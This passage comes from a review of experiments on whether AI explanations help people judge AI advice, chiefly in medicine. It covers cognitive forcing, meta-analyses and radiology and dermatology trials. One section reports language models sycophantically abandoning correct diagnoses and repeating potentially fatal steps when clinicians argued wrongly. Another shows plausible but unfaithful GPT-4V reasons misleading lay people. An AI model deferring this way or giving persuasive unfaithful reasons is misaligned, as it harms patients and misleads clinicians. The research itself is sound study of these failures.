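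Like a heat map, the graph is incomplete, because it shows when the AI's estimate rose but not which movement raised it. The clinicians didn't have to guess, because they took the graph as a suggestion about where to look and judged the movements themselves. A radiologist could treat a heat map the same way. But Sporsem and colleagues had no comparison group, and a mistaken estimate of 76% might have prompted the same second look and extra monitoring. The graph also accompanied an overall risk score, so the tool was closer to a checkable recommendation than to Miller's Prudence.

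How people check an AI's answer may depend on their experience. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, including nurses and students. AICare plots a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and includes a summary written by a language model. Each participant assessed five patients with the tool and five without it.

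In screen recordings from nine senior and three junior clinicians, the seniors inspected points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average and the juniors 0.6 times. The seniors also moved more often between the patient's history and the current results. In interviews, seniors described testing the AI's reasoning against their own, while juniors tended to use the tool to organise their analysis.

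Participants found the work less demanding with the tool and felt more confident. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% among the eight whose results the researchers could compare, which could easily be chance. The seniors improved from 56% to 80%, while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%. The groups are far too small to establish a difference, but the results raise the possibility that a tool designed for checking mainly helps people who already know what to check. Confidence also rose without a clear gain in accuracy, which is another reason for caution.

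### Making people think first

Another approach keeps the recommendation but makes it harder to accept without thinking. Doctors already use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose, and psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with an AI:

- People made their own decision first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds.
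- People waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer.
- People saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it.

The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Comparison groups either had no AI or saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. One of the groups that saw them immediately also got a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

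Together, the forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing everything at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people less willing to accept correct suggestions, and Miller notes that it did not significantly improve overall performance. Forcing may therefore make people more sceptical without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This could be a particular problem with experts. In studies cited by Le and colleagues, radiologists who decided first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

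The waits also add up over a working day. Waiting 30 seconds on each of forty loan applications takes 20 minutes, and an officer might spend that time reading emails. Forcing discourages people from accepting an answer at once, but it doesn't help them check it. An officer who had to wait before seeing the list of points for a refused loan still couldn't tell whether the applicant would default. Forcing should work best when people can use the pause to apply their own knowledge, as when a doctor examines the patient before looking at the AI's diagnosis.

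### When the expert's view steers the model

Deciding first creates a new problem if the expert then tells a language model what they think. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran 21 versions of eight models, all of which now have successors. Each model first read a case and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then read the same case with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to do its own analysis.

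When the reasoning came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain came from copying, since the answer was on the expert's list. When the reasoning was misguided and left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed it an average of 5.4 points less often. This effect ranged from almost nothing in some models to a drop of about 30 points in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

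The misguided reasoning also included next steps that could harm the patient, which medical raters had graded by how serious the harm might be. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 attempts. A doctor might take such a list for an independent second opinion, even though part of it repeated the doctor's own mistake.

The models also differed in how often they changed a diagnosis when a clinician argued against it. GPT-4o changed a wrong diagnosis every time a clinician argued for the right one, but it also changed a right diagnosis 97% of the time when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 set to reason at greater length corrected only about 27% of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned about 6% of their right ones. So a model's agreement or disagreement with a clinician may reflect how readily it changes its answers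 rather than which diagnosis is right.

One simple measure was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure. This recovered most of the lost accuracy in the three models Lopez and colleagues tried it on, and kept the benefit of expert input. Another was to run a case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. The models then repeated 5% of the potentially fatal steps, down from 32%, and kept 73% of the helpful ones. These were simulations, so they don't show how often doctors would have noticed the bad advice or acted on it.

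The finding matters for evaluative AI because the expert starts by naming a hypothesis. A statistical model that calculates weights of evidence gives the same weights whichever diagnosis the doctor favours, but a language model might find more evidence for basal cell carcinoma because the doctor had just suggested it. Lopez and colleagues did not test requests of that kind, but for models that agree too readily they advise getting the AI's own list of diagnoses before sharing any reasoning with it. The doctor can still decide first, as long as they record the decision where the model can't read it. The model can then assess the evidence for every likely diagnosis from the case alone, and the doctor can compare that assessment with their own decision.

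## Do explanations improve decisions beyond the prediction itself?

A doctor can benefit from comparing their own diagnosis with an AI's, even if the AI gives no reasons. So an experiment that compares doctors who see an AI's diagnosis and explanation with doctors who have no AI can't show what the explanation added. It would be better to compare them with doctors who see only the AI's diagnosis.

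### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) made both comparisons by combining 33 studies from 27 articles. Haag put the different tasks on one scale using the standardized mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardized difference of 0.5 means 5 points.

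| Answer with explanation, compared with | Standardized difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 | Yes |
| Prediction-only support, all studies | 0.09 | Yes |
| Prediction-only support, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| Prediction-only support, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| Prediction-only support, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |

If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation would score about 5 points higher than people with no AI, but only about 1 point higher than people who saw the answer alone. The 95% interval for the 1-point difference runs from 0.01 to 0.16 standard deviations, or 0.1 to 1.6 points, so the true average could be close to zero. Most of the benefit seems to come from the answer, although the two averages come from partly different experiments and can't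 simply be subtracted.

Haag rated the risk of bias with a checklist designed for randomised trials. Common faults were an unclear method of assigning people to groups, dropping participants after assignment, and not setting an analysis plan in advance. Only four studies were at high risk, but without them the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The average effects were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the effect for feature attributions was reliably above zero, but the intervals for the other two are wide enough to include a modest benefit or harm, so this doesn't make attributions the best choice.

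Most of the experiments are consistent with an effect that is small nearly everywhere. A small average can also come from large effects in opposite directions, and Haag thinks the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task. The results did vary more than chance would predict, but five unusual results out of 68 accounted for most of the extra variation, and removing them hardly changed the average.

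Explanations can also have opposing effects within one experiment. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Feature attributions directly reduced harmful reliance on the AI, but they also raised people's trust in its competence, which increased harmful reliance.

### People and AI against the better of the two

Improving on prediction-only support is a weak test if the AI would do better without the human. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used the stricter test of complementary performance, which requires people and AI together to outperform either alone. The paper combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

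People with an AI did 0.64 better on the standardized scale than people alone. But they did 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether people saw an explanation made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant.

What did matter was who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

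| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. They advise researchers to put less effort into explanations and more into dividing the work, so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Very few of the experiments they reviewed had divided the work this way.

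### Learning from the results

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the averages included groups that received this feedback.

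Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments, again comparing people and AI together with the better of the two alone:

| Conditions with explanations | Standardized difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations were associated with clearly worse decisions when people received no feedback. With feedback, explanations tended to be associated with better decisions, but the interval includes zero. The reanalysis found no evidence that feedback affected decisions when people saw no explanations.

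Explanations and feedback on outcomes could work together. Suppose a credit officer practises on old loans and learns after each one whether the borrower repaid. If the officer sees only the model's risk scores, they learn roughly how often it is right. If they also see the list of points behind each score, they may notice that the model is often wrong when a short time in the job made the difference. They can then check such cases more carefully. An officer who saw the lists but never learned the results might not discover this.

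The evidence for this account is weak, though, because no study in the set experimentally varied whether people got feedback. The ten studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, their participants may have been better at the task relative to the AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues found to matter a great deal. Only three of the ten reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case, so there is also little direct evidence of learning.

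The loss of 0.31 measures how far people with an explained answer fell short of either people or the AI working alone, whichever did better, so it doesn't mean that removing the explanations would have helped.

### Heat maps in a factory and on chest X-rays

Some experiments have found much larger benefits than the average, including two with experts doing realistic work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and 113 American radiologists. The workers checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects such as missing parts, and the radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which are areas of abnormal tissue. Everyone saw an AI's score for each image, from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a problem. Half of each group, chosen at random, also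 saw a heat map of the parts of the image that the score was based on.

Because most of the images were normal, the main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on normal and abnormal images.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
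| Right AI answers accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heat maps improved balanced accuracy in both experiments without slowing people down. But only the factory workers got better at rejecting wrong answers. The radiologists found the same share of lesions with or without the heat map. They improved because they raised false alarms on about 23% of the normal X-rays instead of 32%, and each false alarm can mean an unnecessary scan.

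One likely reason for the difference is that the workers could check the heat map. They had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were judging, and the map marked where the two seemed to differ, so they could easily see when it marked a spot where nothing was missing. Radiologists can't check a heat map this way because they have no picture of the same patient's lungs without the lesion.

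Alternatively, the heat maps may mainly have made people more willing to follow a good AI. The researchers told participants that the AI could make mistakes but not how accurate it was, and a score of 84 alone gives little reason to trust an unknown system. This would explain why the radiologists accepted more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, but not why the factory workers rejected more of the wrong ones.

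The results on wrong answers also rest on very few images. The AI's reported scores imply that it made only five mistakes in each experiment (two missed problems and three false alarms). A heat map that happened to be helpful or misleading on one or two of those images could have changed the figures considerably. Experiments that show clinicians many more wrong answers better test whether explanations help them notice the errors.

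Explanations also failed to improve decisions in an experiment reported in *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026). The 139 participants had a background in cybersecurity and had to decide whether to block possibly malicious web domains. Those with security knowledge trusted the AI less after seeing its explanations. The explanations didn't make the work feel more demanding. Participants' comments suggest that they had their own criteria for a dangerous domain, and that seeing the AI's criteria raised doubts. If those doubts had arisen mostly when the AI was wrong, performance should have improved.

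### First the answer, then the reasons

Another way to separate the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation is to show them one at a time. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with 27 students and visual puzzles in which one picture is missing from a pattern of shapes. For each puzzle, students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Finally, they saw an explanation, either a heat map or a few lines written by a language model, and could change their answer again.

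| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate after seeing the answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. The rise in confidence was small, and some of it could have come from seeing the puzzle a third time. The news experiment by Wang and colleagues could not separate the effects of the answer and the explanation.

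Cohen and colleagues also checked whether explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. When the AI's answer was wrong and differed from the student's first choice, students were correct 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

In a second experiment, 100 students each received one kind of support, with an AI that was right on six of ten harder puzzles. Students working alone got 24.6% right, while those with the AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each option made no significant difference.

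The third experiment had a very different result. In it, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Support | Correct | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
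| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's own explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the group of students who saw the AI's own explanations did better than the AI alone. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they were not simply more trusting.

A logic question contains all the information needed to answer it, so students could check each step of the explanation against the text. In the visual puzzles, they first had to translate the explanation's sentences back into shapes. But the experiments also used different models and different explanations, so Cohen and colleagues can't say which difference caused the results to differ. Each group in the logic experiment had only 20 students, and even the best group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. Most professional decisions are also harder to check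 than a logic question.

### What participants were told

When people in these experiments use an AI poorly, the experiment may be partly to blame. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out a better one from the same information. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast says rain is likely has not made a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

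Their main example is a person deciding whether to book a flight that may be late. To choose well, the person has to know how the experiment will score each outcome and how likely a delay is given what is on the screen. The best choice is the one with the highest expected score.

Suppose a flight has a 30% chance of being delayed. Not booking scores 0, booking a punctual flight scores 1, and booking a delayed one loses 4 points. The expected score for booking is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so a participant should not book, although the flight will probably be on time. If the penalty for a delay were only 1 point, the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and booking would be right. Participants who don't know the scores have to guess the penalty, and their guesses will differ.

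Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with an AI. Thirty-nine concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, but only 10 of those had given any group of participants enough information to support such a claim.

Senoner and colleagues' participants didn't know how often the AI was right, so we can't say how often they should have followed it. Cohen and colleagues told students in their first experiment that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. But that figure averaged two models, one right 88% of the time and the other 63%, and students saw answers from both.

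This objection weakens claims that people use AI irrationally more than it weakens the comparison with prediction-only support. If neither group knows how accurate the AI is, a difference between them can still be due to the explanation, but the difference may not be the same size in a workplace. A radiologist who has seen a tool's error rates may gain less from a heat map that is only reassuring, and more from one that helps them find the errors. Showing people the results would tell them something about the AI's accuracy, so they could learn how far to trust it.

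### When the AI is far ahead

Some newer systems do much better than the doctors in comparison groups. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

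The study compared the system with doctors working without it, but the scores show how hard it would be for a doctor to improve on its answers. Suppose a doctor is right in 36% of all cases, and also in 36% of those the AI gets wrong. The AI makes 17 errors in every 100 cases, so a doctor who recognised every error and otherwise followed the AI would correct about 6 of them and reach 89%. A doctor who overruled the AI in 20 of every 100 cases, chosen at random, would fall to about 68%. To match the AI's accuracy, nearly three quarters of the answers the doctor rejected would have to be wrong, because rejecting a right answer always loses a correct diagnosis, while rejecting a wrong one gains one only 36% of the time.

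In that position, an explanation could do much better than prediction-only support just by persuading the doctor to overrule the AI less often. But persuasion alone can't raise the doctor's accuracy above the AI's own 83%. Only an explanation that exposed the AI's errors could add some of the remaining 6 points, and one that raised doubts about correct answers could lower accuracy by far more than that.

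The gap may be narrower in a hospital. Specialists usually handle such difficult cases, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that none took part in the comparison. A doctor who sees the patient may also notice something missing from the AI's input, which would make some of their objections better than these figures indicate. But the article also reports that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, so the gap could grow as the models improve.

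Microsoft's AI diagnostic system was tested on simulated cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that these did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study that could measure how well doctors do with the system. To find out what the system's reasoning adds, the study would need a group of doctors who see only the diagnosis.

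## Do explanations help clinicians notice the AI's errors?

Several clinical experiments have compared doctors who see only an AI's answer with doctors who also see reasons for it. Pooled results suggest that reasons add little on average, but this average combines cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. To test whether poor reasons alert doctors to a wrong answer, researchers have to show doctors some wrong answers and report those cases separately.

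### Wrong advice with reasons attached

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021). Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a worst one (0). Clinicians received the points assigned to the drug they picked.

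Each participant saw 17 cases. Five had no AI recommendations, and the other 12 came with a list of five drugs recommended by a simulated AI. In four of those 12, the researchers had put a bad choice at the top of the list. For example, the top drug for a patient with heart disease linked to high blood pressure was venlafaxine, which is less suitable for such patients.

Each clinician saw recommendations with no explanation and with three kinds of explanation. One was a statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, without giving a real reason for it. Another was a feature attribution naming four facts from the patient's history. The third gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone who can't sleep.

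| Explanation | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty statement | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature attribution | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any AI, clinicians scored 0.357. Correct advice didn't reliably improve on that, with or without an explanation. Wrong advice lowered the average to 0.299, and none of the explanations reliably prevented the loss. The feature attribution had the lowest score, the only score in the table reliably below what clinicians scored alone. But it was not reliably different from the score with no explanation, so it doesn't prove that the attribution did harm.

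The clinicians felt about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice (3.62 and 3.65 on a five-point scale). Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it, but greater familiarity went with slightly worse choices and more confidence in them.

The scores measure agreement with five specialists, and real patients might have done well on a drug that earned no points. Jacobs and colleagues also told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, so participants could not learn how far to trust the AI. The attribution was not designed to reveal the error, so a fairer test would use explanations that contain a sign of it.

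### A fault that the heat map could reveal

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some had help from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model, for instance, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps explaining the biased models' diagnoses highlighted parts of the X-ray that had no bearing on the disease, so attentive clinicians had a chance to notice the problem.

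| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding the heat map raised it by about two points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results are compatible with a benefit of up to about 7 points, but even that would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

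This result counts against the idea that a faithful explanation protects people by exposing a model's faults. In the loan example, an officer can see at once that "savings, plus four" is absurd, but a patch of colour in the wrong part of an X-ray is easier to excuse because the reader may assume the model has detected something they missed.

Marking the right place can also make doctors agree with the AI faster. In another experiment, 220 American doctors, most of them still in training, judged eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right on six and wrong on two. Some doctors saw a box around the suspicious area, a "local" explanation because it concerns that particular image. Others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had named, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. This is a "global" explanation because it describes how the AI works in general.

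| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice, when right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on the advice, when wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The box helped doctors accept the AI's correct answers but did not detectably help them when the AI was wrong. Doctors also agreed with the AI faster when they saw a box, whether or not the AI was right. Among radiologists, the box helped more than the typical example only when the AI gave correct advice with low confidence. Among other doctors, it helped more only when the AI's confidence was high. Perhaps radiologists wanted evidence when the AI's confidence was low, while the other doctors were persuaded only when it was high.

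The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none. Each doctor also saw only two wrong answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in how many errors they caught.

A high confidence score, like a persuasive explanation, can lead clinicians to rely on an AI too much. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians an AI for detecting breast cancer and varied how much information accompanied its answers. More explanation did not steadily improve their trust or accuracy. High confidence scores made them trust the AI more and rely on it too much, which lowered their accuracy, while low scores made them slower and more cautious. The sample was small and spanned several jobs, so the study provides little evidence about which display would work best.

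### The same reasons for lay people and doctors

Medical knowledge should offer some protection against explanations that persuade without informing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. The lay people each saw 12 pictures and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI classified 10 of them correctly. The physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time.

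Everyone saw a diagnosis predicted by an image classifier. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see it with one of four additions: the classifier's confidence, a heat map, three similar pictures, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can read images. They gave GPT-4V the picture and the diagnosis and asked it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so its reasons could be plausible without being faithful.

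For lay people, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats come in the same order in every column. Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as you would expect if they made people follow the AI more without helping them judge it. Written reasons gave the best overall result only because the AI was right five times out of six. In the first two columns, the differences from the bare prediction could each be due to chance, but the gap between the two columns was reliably wider with written reasons.

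One picture shows how the explanations misled people. The classifier had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V explained the label by pointing to the mole's asymmetry, colour and border. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and lay participants had just read about it in a tutorial. The description fitted the picture well enough, but harmless moles can be asymmetric too.

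Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation rated poorly, written reasons still raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps did, and by about 9 points more than similar pictures. The quality of the reasons can't have been what convinced these readers. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

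Written reasons were no safer when they were rated highly. Among highly rated explanations, written reasons were about 12 points more harmful than heat maps when the AI was wrong. An explanation can describe a picture accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. However, the dermatologists agreed only moderately in their ratings, so the distinction between good and poor explanations was unclear.

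### How well did the doctors resist?

By contrast, the physicians' accuracy barely changed in any format when the AI was wrong. Across all cases, they named the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time on their own and about 33% with the AI. The bare prediction helped most, adding 25.8 percentage points, and written reasons helped least, adding 17.7. Heat maps and similar pictures added 21.6 and 21.0.

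Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them from the AI's errors. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but that for a less experienced reader, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

That may be true, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen by 21 points. And if a doctor replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, the accuracy figure wouldn't change, even though the AI had misled them. So we can't tell from accuracy alone how often the physicians followed bad advice.

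They also made limited use of good advice. If they had copied the AI's answer into the first box, they would have been right about 79% of the time. Counting all three of their answers, their accuracy rose from 16.1% to about 60%, so they often seem to have ranked the AI's diagnosis below their own. This is a sensible way to treat a second opinion, but it means part of their resistance to the AI's errors was a general reluctance to rank its diagnosis first.

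A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise matters, because the students did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also counted participants as "deferential" if they got every picture wrong that the AI got wrong. This was less common among physicians than students, and less common among people who knew more about skin disease. But the label also fits someone who ignored the AI and failed those pictures unaided, so it partly measures skill. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had done worse before they saw the AI's advice.

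Written reasons did make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without the AI, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written reasons the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Only about 40 physicians saw each format, so the result needs replicating. If it is replicated, written reasons might help physicians recognise which of their diagnoses deserve a second opinion, even if the reasons don't make those diagnoses more accurate.

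In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in the use of AI could protect doctors who lack specialist knowledge from the AI's errors. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

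The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with the planted errors scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only the three faulty cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. The course clearly didn't prevent this loss. It may have reduced it, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial also didn't vary the explanation, so it can't show what effect the explanation had.

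### Seeing the AI's answer first

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, each person who used the formats made two decisions about every picture. Half made their own diagnosis first and then decided again after seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer with the picture, made a decision, and then reconsidered it with the answer hidden.

Whether participants answered before or after seeing the AI's answer made no reliable difference to their final accuracy. Lay people were half a point more accurate when they answered first, and physicians were two points less accurate, but both differences were well within chance. The share of deferential participants was higher among those who saw the AI's answer first, though none of the increases was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between participants. The average increase among lay people was 8.4 points. The largest increase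 among physicians was 19 points, for those who saw written reasons.

Doctors may find written reasons harder to resist when they see them before forming an opinion, but the groups in the 2025 paper were too small to tell, and "deferential" is a doubtful measure of resistance. Columbia DBMI goes further than these results support when it calls the order effect a weak point in the physicians' defences, as does Xu in describing their deference to written reasons shown first as particularly strong.

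There is also evidence for showing advice early. Earlier research on diagnostic tools found that suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. The two findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, which helps if the advice is usually right and hurts when it is wrong. The case for making doctors decide first therefore depends on how good the AI is and how much harm its mistakes cause.

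### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Written reasons ranked last among Xu's physicians but first in an experiment with radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short patient description and one or two scans.

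A control group of 24 worked without AI. The rest saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The "standard" format gave one diagnosis in about 60 words, sometimes with a brief reason. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each. The third gave a chain-of-thought explanation of about 190 words, leading from the findings to one diagnosis.

| Format | Gain over no AI, in points | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
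|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Where the table gives a range, the figure depended on whether the reasons given with the diagnosis were correct. For the five-diagnosis format, following the advice means choosing the first diagnosis listed.

Only the chain-of-thought group did reliably better than the control group. It also beat the standard-format group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists see when the AI was wrong.

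The last column supports this only when chain-of-thought explanations are compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with chain-of-thought explanations as with the standard format, so the extra 130 words of reasoning did not help them reject more errors. When the AI gave the right diagnosis for incorrect reasons, 94% of the chain-of-thought group accepted it, compared with 81% of the standard group. Either the radiologists recognised a good diagnosis despite the bad reasons, or they weren't checking the reasons closely.

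Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did badly because five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so a doctor stops thinking of others. That possibility should worry designers who want to give experts several options. They cite research on fault trees, diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, in which people fail to notice missing branches. Unlike Miller's evaluative AI, Spitzer's list also put the AI's top-ranked diagnosis first, so it was still a recommendation, with four alternatives.

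The formats are also hard to compare because asking GPT-4 for a different kind of explanation changed its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step (chain of thought) and in 15 with the standard format. When it listed possible diagnoses, the first was right in 13 cases, and the right one appeared somewhere on the list in 16. The chain-of-thought group therefore had better advice as well as a longer explanation.

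One extra correct answer from the AI could account for much of the 7.2-point difference. Suppose that, for one of the 20 cases, the advice was wrong in the standard format and right in the chain-of-thought format, so that nobody solved the case with the first and 90% solved it with the second. That case alone would add 4.5 points (0.9 ÷ 20) to the chain-of-thought group's average, more than half of the difference. The true contribution was probably smaller, since some radiologists would have solved the case despite wrong advice.

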